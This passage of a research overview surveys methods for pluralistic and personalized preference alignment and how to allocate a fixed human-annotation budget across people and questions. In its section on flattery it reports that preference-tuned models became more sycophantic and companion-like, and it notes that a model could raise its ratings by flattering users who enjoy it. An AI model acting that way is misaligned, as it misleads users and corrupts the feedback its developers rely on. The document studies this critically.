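A developer could model people separately instead of choosing one compromise. An early example is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label a text. The developer then specifies the makeup of a "jury", and the system combines the predicted labels of annotators who match it. For a question about car-free streets, half the jurors could be people who depend on deliveries. The developer has to state whose opinions count, and can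 change the jury without collecting new labels.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes each person as a mixture of a few learned types. Training places the answers and the types as points in a space. A person's ideal point is a weighted average of the types, and the person tends to prefer the answer closer to it. Suppose one type, at 0, wants to keep car access and another, at 1, wants as few cars as possible. Someone who is 30% the first type and 70% the second has an ideal point of 0.7. If answer A is at 0.9 and answer B is at 0.2, this person would probably choose A, which is 0.2 away, over B, which is 0.5 away. For a new user, the developer keeps the types fixed and learns only the weights, which takes few comparisons.

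PAL did best on pairs of pictures with added colour filters, where two artificial groups preferred different colours. It predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. On real comparisons of summaries, going from one type to five raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%. Chen and colleagues think the gain was small because rigid instructions to annotators had removed the differences from existing datasets. Another possible explanation is that people differ little about summaries. In simulations with few comparisons per person, learning several types did worse than learning one.

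Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, doesn't need a fixed list of types. An encoder network takes several of a person's choices and outputs a short list of numbers, z, with an estimate of their uncertainty. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, z). Training adjusts both networks until some of a person's choices predict that person's other choices. A new user answers two to eight questions from a fixed set, and the encoder estimates z from the answers.

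The researchers tested this on two artificial users, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest one. With a Llama 2 model, the method predicted 76% of their choices, compared with 47% for a standard reward model. But the test included only pairs on which the two users disagreed, so a model that gave each answer a single score had to mispredict one user's choice on every pair. With four artificial users and a smaller model, the figures were 61% and 53%. In the language experiments, the researchers trained only the reward model and did not use it to train a chat assistant.

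*PAL* and variational preference learning both need to know which choices came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) treats this as a weakness and proposes a method that learns from anonymous data the main ways preferences vary. That would help with existing datasets, many of which don't identify annotators.

### Personalized models with real and simulated users

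PRISM-X is a more demanding test because the people who judged the personalized model were the ones whose preferences it had learned. Kirk and colleagues used a method, similar to PAL, that learns a shared set of components and mixes them, with different weights for each user, into ten artificial tokens (units of input) that the model reads before the prompt. Training also produces tokens for a generic user, which the model can use for anyone whose preferences it hasn't learned.

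Participants rated the personalized model only slightly higher than the one tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, and after full conversations they weren't significantly more likely to rank it first. They said they would pay 43 cents more a week for the personalized model than for the original, and 33 cents more for the pooled model than for the original. Both tuned models kept their advantage in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the training data wasn't designed to cover. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already personalize a little, since people who want different things often ask different questions.

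The longer written descriptions of the user took up 58 times as much input as the ten tokens and did worse than no personalization. The most capable current models may use such descriptions better than the Llama models tested here.

Researchers more often test these methods on simulated users, as in the MaxMin-RLHF and variational preference learning experiments. PRISM-X compares simulated users with real ones and shows what such tests can miss. GPT-4o judged the participants' own conversations and also played each participant in new conversations with the same four models. GPT-5.4 then scored how the real and simulated users wrote.

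| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the first model shown as best | 24% | 45% |
| Ranked the last model shown as best | 29% | 7% |
| Flattery and agreement, out of 10 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Attempts to build a relationship, out of 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Natural writing, out of 10 | 7.3 | 2.3 |

The simulated users preferred familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income, while real people also raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. Real users' conversations varied much more from person to person, especially when they discussed their feelings. When a real user became more flattering, the model tended to become more flattering in its next reply, but when a simulated user did, the model tended to become slightly less flattering.

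The simulation still ranked the four models correctly overall, but its favourite matched the real person's in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% for random guessing. When GPT-4o read the real conversations instead of conducting new ones, it chose the person's favourite more often but reversed the order of the personalized and pooled models. Tests with simulated users may therefore correctly show that tuning helps but be wrong about whether personalization adds anything.

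### Combining several models

Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps different perspectives in separate models. A main language model works with several smaller "community" models, each trained on text that expresses a particular perspective or culture. How they work together depends on the form of pluralism the developer wants:

- **Overton.** Every community model comments on the question, and the main model summarises the comments in one answer.
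- **Steerable.** The main model picks the most relevant community model and bases its answer on that model's comment.
- **Distributional.** Each community model gives a probability for every possible reply, and the system averages them, weighting each community by its share of the population.

This design needs writing from every community but no preference pairs. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no later weighting can restore a perspective missing from all the models. They also warn against equal weights. Suppose one community model's replies always support car-free streets and another's always oppose them. With equal weights, half the replies are supportive. If the developer splits the first model into one for cyclists and one for pedestrians, that share rises to two thirds, although nobody's opinion has changed.

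In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested Modular Pluralism on health, using about 13,000 situations that involve competing values and 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They measured Overton pluralism as the share of relevant values that an answer mentioned. Telling a model to include different perspectives covered more values than Modular Pluralism did for all eight models with alignment training and six of the eight without it. With ChatGPT as the main model, answers covered 32% of the relevant values with the instruction, 27% with no instruction and 18% with Modular Pluralism. Human judges also preferred the prompted answers more often.

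The community models' comments often left out relevant points, and the main model could only summarise what it received. When asked about donating one's only kidney, the prompted model mentioned religious and cultural beliefs and unequal access to care, while Modular Pluralism mostly recommended seeking professional advice. Prompting or using no special method also worked best for steerable pluralism. Modular Pluralism did relatively better at matching the proportions of people's answers, and sometimes gave the best result.

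Health may be an unusually bad case for these community models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Modular Pluralism system and a prompted GPT-5.4 both had an average coverage score of 39.2 out of 100 on a broader collection of everyday moral situations. The system's main model had 14 billion parameters, but without a test of that model on its own, we can't tell how much the community models contributed.

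### Training one answer to cover several views

The purpose of that paper, by Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), was to train a single model to write such answers without any special instruction. The training works as follows:

1. For each situation, the dataset lists at least five different perspectives. A language model wrote most of them, and people reviewed the original collection.
2. The model being trained writes a list of perspectives and then a readable summary.
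3. A program compares the two lists by meaning. Each perspective the model wrote can match only one on the reference list, so it can't earn credit for several views with one vague sentence.
4. The model receives a reward for coverage, which is the share of reference perspectives it matched, and a smaller one for uniqueness, the share of its own perspectives that don't repeat one another. A few extra points reward the right format.
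5. Reinforcement learning with GRPO makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

If the reference list has five views and the model writes four, three of which match different references, the model's coverage is 60%. If two of its four views mean the same thing, its uniqueness is 75%.

An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 47.2 on the moral situations. The original version scored 27.3 when it was only instructed to give several perspectives, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with such an instruction. The trained model had an advantage because it had learned from the same kind of reference list that the test used. On a separate benchmark, it scored 0.428, which was higher than the instructed original's 0.337 but lower than GPT-5.4's 0.441.

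When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, the answers kept getting longer as the model padded them to match more references. In a smaller model, however, giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage reduced the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five reference views.

### Which pool does each method need?

| Method | Closest form of pluralism | People or data needed |
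|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF and APPA | None exactly | Enough people from every group to learn its preferences, whatever the group's size |
| Jury learning | Steerable or distributional, depending on the jury | Many annotators with recorded backgrounds |
| PAL and variational preference learning | Steerable, for one user at a time | Several judgments per person, from people who differ in the ways users do |
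| Modular Pluralism | All three | Text from every community, and population shares for distributional answers |
| Overton reinforcement learning | Overton | People who can supply and check the full range of views |

The max–min model in our example gives A two thirds of the time and B one third. Those proportions come from the sizes of the score gaps, not from the 60% of the pool that prefers A, so max–min differs from distributional pluralism even though the two can look alike. Max–min doesn't need a proportional sample, and recruiting extra members of small groups makes their scores more reliable.

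For personalized methods, the variety of the annotator pool limits what the model can learn about people outside it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the people observed in training must differ enough to reveal the shared directions along which preferences vary. For example, if everybody in the pool wants secular advice, the learned types won't include a religious one, and a devout user's answers to a few questions can't add it. Accuracy is therefore a reason to want a diverse pool, even when the developer plans to give every user a separate model.

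In Overton training, a view held by 5% of people has to appear on the reference list once, whether two annotators mention it or two hundred. But a list written by a language model may omit views that are rare in its training text, so people from the relevant communities should check what is missing.

### Flattery and separation

Personalization risks teaching a model to tell people what they like to hear. In PRISM-X, the two tuned models scored half a point higher than the others for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.6 points higher for presenting themselves as companions. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with either trait. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher on a 100-point scale.

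These figures combine the personalized and pooled models, so the problem comes with training on people's immediate preferences, and personalization may not make it worse. The tuned models also gave more specific answers, and specificity raised ratings about twice as much per point as sycophancy did, so part of what people liked was probably useful to them. Still, a model that can recognise which users enjoy flattery can easily raise its ratings by flattering them, so developers should check accuracy and willingness to disagree separately from user ratings.

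People also care how a model learns about them. PRISM-X participants gave methods based on their ratings or stated preferences an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits.

The other worry is that tailored answers could separate people. If group 1 always reads the case for car-free streets and group 2 always reads the case against, both may be satisfied, but neither will learn why the other disagrees. Tailoring length or format carries little of this risk. On public controversies, a developer could personalize the explanation while keeping the main opposing arguments in every answer.

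Personalization can also exaggerate differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing models on questions where groups mostly agree, since a model that still gives them different answers overstates how much they disagree.

### Evasion and false balance

An answer can cover every view without answering the question. Someone who asks which of two medical treatments to choose may get a list of considerations and a suggestion to see a doctor. Training for coverage encourages this because the reward depends on how many views an answer mentions, not on whether it helps the user decide. This objection to coverage is strongest when the user has already given enough information for a recommendation. It is weaker when the choice depends on what the user values, because a good answer can then explain which option suits which priority.

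False balance is harder to prevent. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring both coverage and validity, the share of the model's perspectives that people support or consider defensible. If people hold five views and a model lists four of them plus four invented ones, its coverage is 80% but its validity is only 50%. Overton reinforcement learning has no reward for validity, so it doesn't penalize an invented perspective that differs from the others.

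A view with high validity can still be false, because many people can support a mistake. Giving each view equal space can also make a fringe opinion look as common as the majority's. VITAL includes refusing vaccination among its situations and connects it with health, personal autonomy and the duty to protect others. A model can fairly explain how people weigh autonomy against protecting others, but it should also say plainly what the evidence shows about the vaccine's safety.

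## How should a fixed budget be spread over people and questions?

All of these methods need human judgments, and a developer can afford only so many. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent ten seconds to five minutes on each preference pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At those prices, 1,200 judgments would cost $120 to $840. The developer could use them to judge 1,200 questions (prompts with their candidate responses) once each, or 120 questions ten times each.

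*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people can each try one meal, or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals. The thousand give a better idea of the restaurant as a whole, while the 20 reveal more about particular dishes.

### What a repeated question costs

Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer answers with bullet points. On average 60% do, but the share varies between questions, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If every judgment comes from a different person, the uncertainty in the estimate is given by

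(standard error)² = V_q / N + V_p / (N × K).

Here N is the number of questions and K is the number of judgments on each. V_q is the variance between questions, 0.04 in this example, and V_p is the average variance between people judging the same question, 0.20. The last term is the same for both designs because N × K is 1,200 in each. Repeating questions makes N smaller, which increases V_q / N. The standard error is 1.4 points with 1,200 questions and 2.2 points with 120. At ten judgments per question, the developer would need 3,000 judgments to match the precision of 1,200 questions judged once each.

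Dorner and Hardt prove a similar result for test data in *Don't Label Twice*. The best way to find out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate is to collect one label on each of as many examples as possible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one human rating per document gave more stable results than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. For training data, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2014 study by Lin and colleagues that also favours new examples over repeated judgments.

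This advice weakens when many judgments are wrong. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added errors to the labels on pictures of handwritten digits. The more errors they added, the more it helped a program to relabel old pictures compared with labeling new ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set produced almost no improvement.

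### What a repeated question shows

A single judgment can't show whether another annotator would have disagreed. The table shows how much the developer learns about each question from different ways of dividing 1,200 judgments, if annotators are drawn at random.

| Judgments per question | Questions covered | Standard error of a 60–40 split | Questions with nobody from a group that is 10% of the pool |
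|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 49 points | 90% |
| 3 | 400 | 28 points | 73% |
| 10 | 120 | 15 points | 35% |
| 30 | 40 | 9 points | 4% |
| 100 | 12 | 5 points | Almost none |

Even ten judgments measure a division of opinion poorly. If 60% of the population prefers answer A, a majority of ten randomly chosen people will favour B 17% of the time, and the ten will tie 20% of the time. Three judgments are much worse, because three people will all agree on a quarter of the questions that divide the population in half.

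The 10% group supplies about 120 judgments in every row, so a developer who only wants to know how that group generally feels about bullet points doesn't need to repeat any questions. The developer does need to repeat questions to find out which ones divide people, or how a group judges one particular answer.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested how many people need to judge each item for a model to learn the full split of opinion. In the data, 100 people per item had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli trained a small language model on the judgments of three to 100 of them per item. Ten people per item gave 87–95% of the possible improvement in matching the overall proportions, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50 people.

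Label smoothing is cheaper because it needs no extra judgments. It trains the model to be somewhat unsure about every item, but the model's uncertainty then tracked people's disagreement less closely, with a correlation of at most 0.49, compared with 0.64 after training on all 100 people's judgments. But training on all those judgments made little difference to how often the model predicted the most popular label (77.8% of the time, compared with 76.9% after training on that label alone). Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so using ten people per item instead of one would have cost ten times as much. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ten judgments on one item are worth more than one judgment on each of ten items.

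In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fixed the total number of human judgments in simulations of model testing. They fitted the simulations to real datasets and created one model that answered exactly as people do and another that was partly random. Then they looked for the smallest number of judgments that would reliably tell the two apart. For the DICES safety conversations, a test based on the majority's verdict needed 1,000 judgments, one per conversation. A test that compared the full range of opinion needed 500, with 80 people judging each conversation.

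That second design covers only about six conversations, which is too few to represent what people ask a chatbot. Six look sufficient in the simulation partly because the worse model has the same kind of fault in every conversation, whereas a real model might fail only on medical questions. The best number of people per conversation also depended on the measure of reliability, and it was seven when the measure was the width of the confidence interval. Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their advice on newly collected data, and it concerns tests rather than training.

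Collecting two judgments per question is a useful compromise between one and ten. With 600 questions judged twice, the developer can estimate to within about two percentage points how often two people agree, but can't tell which questions are divisive. In three datasets examined in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), the first extra judgment on an item improved predictions about three times as much as the next one. With a fixed budget, spreading judgments across items also did better than concentrating them on a few in all 15 comparisons.

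Paying for ten judgments on a question and keeping only the majority's choice discards most of the information in them. But *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) finds in theory that a method using every label learns faster only if it correctly models how people produce labels. Combined labels are slower to learn from, but they are safer if the method's assumptions are wrong.

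### How many different people?

The 1,200 judgments could come from 1,200 people or from 12 people who each make 100. Someone who likes long answers will probably favour them every time, so 100 judgments from one person contain less information about the public than 100 from different people. Survey statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective number of judgments = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

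where n is the total, m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,200 judgments are worth about 630 independent ones when each person makes ten, but only 110 when each makes 100. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows how much this can matter. When its simulations of DICES took account of the same annotators judging many conversations, the best number of annotators per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on one measure.

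Using more annotators can also make a model worse if the training method can't handle their differences. In the robot experiment by Yuan and colleagues, spreading the same number of preference pairs over 100 annotators instead of ten made the existing reward models worse but hardly affected the model with four specialised scorers. A developer training a single model for everybody should usually ask more people for fewer judgments each, while a developer who wants to learn individual tastes might ask 60 people for 20 each.

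### Quotas, extra recruits and weights

Random recruitment leaves the mix of annotators partly to chance, but a developer can fix it in advance with a quota, for example by requiring that ten of every 100 annotators come from a particular group. The developer can also apply a quota to each question, so that one of its ten annotators always comes from the group. Without this second quota, 35% of questions would have no annotator from the group. Adding it costs nothing extra, although one member can't show how the rest of the group would judge.

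If the pool has already been recruited and some groups are too small, the developer can give their judgments more weight, as Xu and colleagues recommend. Survey researchers call this post-stratification, and its cost is easy to calculate. If each person has a weight w, the precision of a weighted average is that of an unweighted sample of

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

people. This is the effective sample size. Suppose a pool has 100 people, but a group that makes up 30% of the public supplied only ten of them. The developer triples those ten people's weights to 3 and reduces the others' to 0.78, so that the total stays at 100. The squared weights add up to 144, and the effective sample size is 100² / 144, or about 69. The average now has the right mix, but it is only as precise as one from 69 people. The ten people's personal quirks also count three times as much.

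Recruiting too many members of a small group and then reducing their weight loses less precision, and the developer learns more about the group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the public, and the developer recruits 30 of its members in a pool of 100. Weights of 0.33 for them and 1.29 for everyone else restore the right proportions. The weighting reduces the effective sample size to 84, but the standard error of a 60–40 split within the group falls from 15 points with 10 members to 9 with 30.

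The same formula applies to the sortition weights described earlier. But no weight can add an opinion that nobody in the pool holds.

### Choosing whom to ask next

A developer can also use earlier judgments to decide which ones to collect next. In ordinary active learning, a program sends annotators the examples for which a model's predictions are least certain. *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?* (Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, 2023) used a similar approach to decide which examples needed several judgments, and reduced the judgments required by at least 24% on average. *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) trained a model with a separate output for each annotator and matched the results of the full dataset with 70% less annotation.

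van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, added a choice of person. Once the program has picked a text, it selects one annotator at random or by one of three rules:

- **Rare labels.** Ask whoever has most often given the label that is rarest so far.
- **Unfamiliar texts.** Ask the person whose earlier texts were least like this one.
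- **Unusual annotators.** Ask the person whose texts and labels differ most from other annotators'.

On the larger DICES dataset, which has about 73 judgments per conversation, these methods needed 30–38% fewer judgments than training on all of them. Picking annotators at random saved 37%, so most of the saving came from collecting judgments one at a time instead of all 73 at once. On two datasets with only three or four judgments per text, choosing annotators made a negligible difference.

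The rules did affect whose views the model learned. Asking unusual annotators gave the best predictions for the 10% of people the model served worst, but it made the predicted split of opinion less accurate overall. By the end, only 17% of conversations in the training data showed about the right amount of disagreement, compared with 64% when the program chose people at random. A developer who seeks out dissenters must remember that they will be more common in the data than in the population. The experiments reused existing judgments, so they assumed that everyone would be available when asked.

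Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with a model's guesses about what each person would choose, then replace some of the guesses with that person's real choices. Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition, ranks every possible question to every person by multiplying three numbers:

1. **Expected error.** If the first model gives answer A an 80% chance and other models agree, the expected squared error is 0.16. If the other models put the chance at 30%, it is 0.46, so asking the person is more useful.
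2. **Priority.** The developer can give some people a higher weight, perhaps because the product is meant for them.
3. **Disadvantage.** People whose preferences the models predict badly count for more. At the strongest setting in the main tests, someone with an accuracy score of 0.75 counts about twice as much as someone with 0.90.

The program asks the top-ranked question, updates that person's estimated score and ranks the questions again. With real choices for 20% of the comparisons, average label accuracy rose from about 82 to 90 out of 100, compared with about 85 under random selection. For the worst-served tenth of people, it rose from about 77 to 87, compared with 82 under random selection.

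Ding and colleagues then trained models with DPO. The new method achieved 75–86% of the improvement that real choices for every comparison would have brought, compared with 50–59% for the best existing method they trained with. That lead was only 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 100. Doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of people, with no adjustment for disadvantage, gave them more than a third of the questions and made their labels nine or ten points more accurate. But the developer's priorities barely affected what the model learned. Across four settings for priority and disadvantage, results for people in the training data were within 0.13 points of one another.

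The people in the training experiment were also simulated, as were the choices treated as their real preferences. In a small check, 13 human judges ranked answers written for these simulated people and put the new method ahead of random selection. But they were judging what would suit someone else, so the method still needs to be tested on real users' own preferences.

### Can simulated annotators fill the gaps?

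Simulated people are cheap, so researchers may be tempted to use them wherever they have too few annotators. A written profile represents each person, and a language model predicts what that person would choose. Ding and colleagues call these simulated people "personas", a term they take from PERSONA, a testbed for pluralistic alignment that Castricato and colleagues introduced in 2024.

In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) have a language model answer a survey as many different characters, looking especially for characters who disagree on questions where the others agree. A program then selects a small set of characters and adjusts their weights until their combined answers match the public's on some of the questions, without trying to match each character to a real person. The remaining questions are used to test whether the same weights produce a match there too.

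Across 14 surveys of Americans, the average squared error on these test questions was 0.014, which means the estimated share of people choosing an option was typically off by about 12 percentage points. Each survey cost about 80 cents. A random sample of 17 real people would have a similar error on a question that divides the public 60–40. But a developer can reduce that error by asking more real people, while adding more simulated people may simply repeat the same bias.

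The method also needs real answers to choose the weights. In tests across countries, variety among the characters mattered more on average than creating them for the right country, but characters made for the country helped on questions where cultures differ. Those are the questions where a developer would most want a diverse pool. The surveys offered fixed options, so good results on them don't show that simulated people can judge two long answers.

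However, PRISM-X's simulated users often chose whichever model they saw first, unlike the real participants. In Ding and colleagues' data, the models' guesses were less accurate for some people than for others, so replacing everyone with a simulation would treat people unequally even if average accuracy were high. Simulations may be most useful for deciding which questions to ask real people.

A developer who wants to go further should first compare the simulation with human judgments. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can stand in for annotators, recommends at least 100 items. With ten people judging each item, that takes 1,000 judgments, most of the budget in our example. The check is worthwhile only if the developer would otherwise need many thousands more human judgments.

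### Which questions repay a broad pool?

When a question has a right answer, the choice between experts and a larger group depends on price and accuracy. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and costs five times as much per judgment as an ordinary annotator. In the earlier example, matching such an expert took nine independent annotators who were each right 70% of the time, so the expert is cheaper. But if ordinary annotators are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is almost as accurate as the expert and costs 40% less.

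No such exchange rate exists for preferences, because an expert's preference for short answers counts no more than anyone else's. The table shows one way a developer might use 1,200 ordinary judgments, or the money they would cost, on different kinds of question.

| Question | Whom to ask | How to spread the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Is the drug dose right? | A few experts | One per question, with a second opinion on doubtful cases |
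| Which length or tone do users prefer? | A broad sample of users | 1,200 questions judged once, with few judgments per person |
| How divided is the public over car-free streets? | A representative sample, with quotas | 40 questions judged by 30 people each |
| Does a joke hurt a small minority? | A broad sample with extra members of that minority | 40 questions judged by 30 people each, half of them from the minority |

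Preferences about length and tone don't require several people to rate the same question, because length and tone matter in almost every answer and the reward model can learn the pattern across questions. An opinion about one joke is less useful for predicting an opinion about the next, so it is worth asking more people about each joke.

Many answers raise several of these questions at once, and a developer may not know in advance which matters most. MultiPref's design could help. As *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it, two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary annotators judged each pair of answers, rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. A developer could do this for 100 pairs, or 400 judgments in all, before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget. If the experts and the ordinary annotators differ mainly about truthfulness, the remaining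 money should go to experts. If they differ mainly about helpfulness, the experts may want something that ordinary users don't, and the money is better spent on a broader pool.
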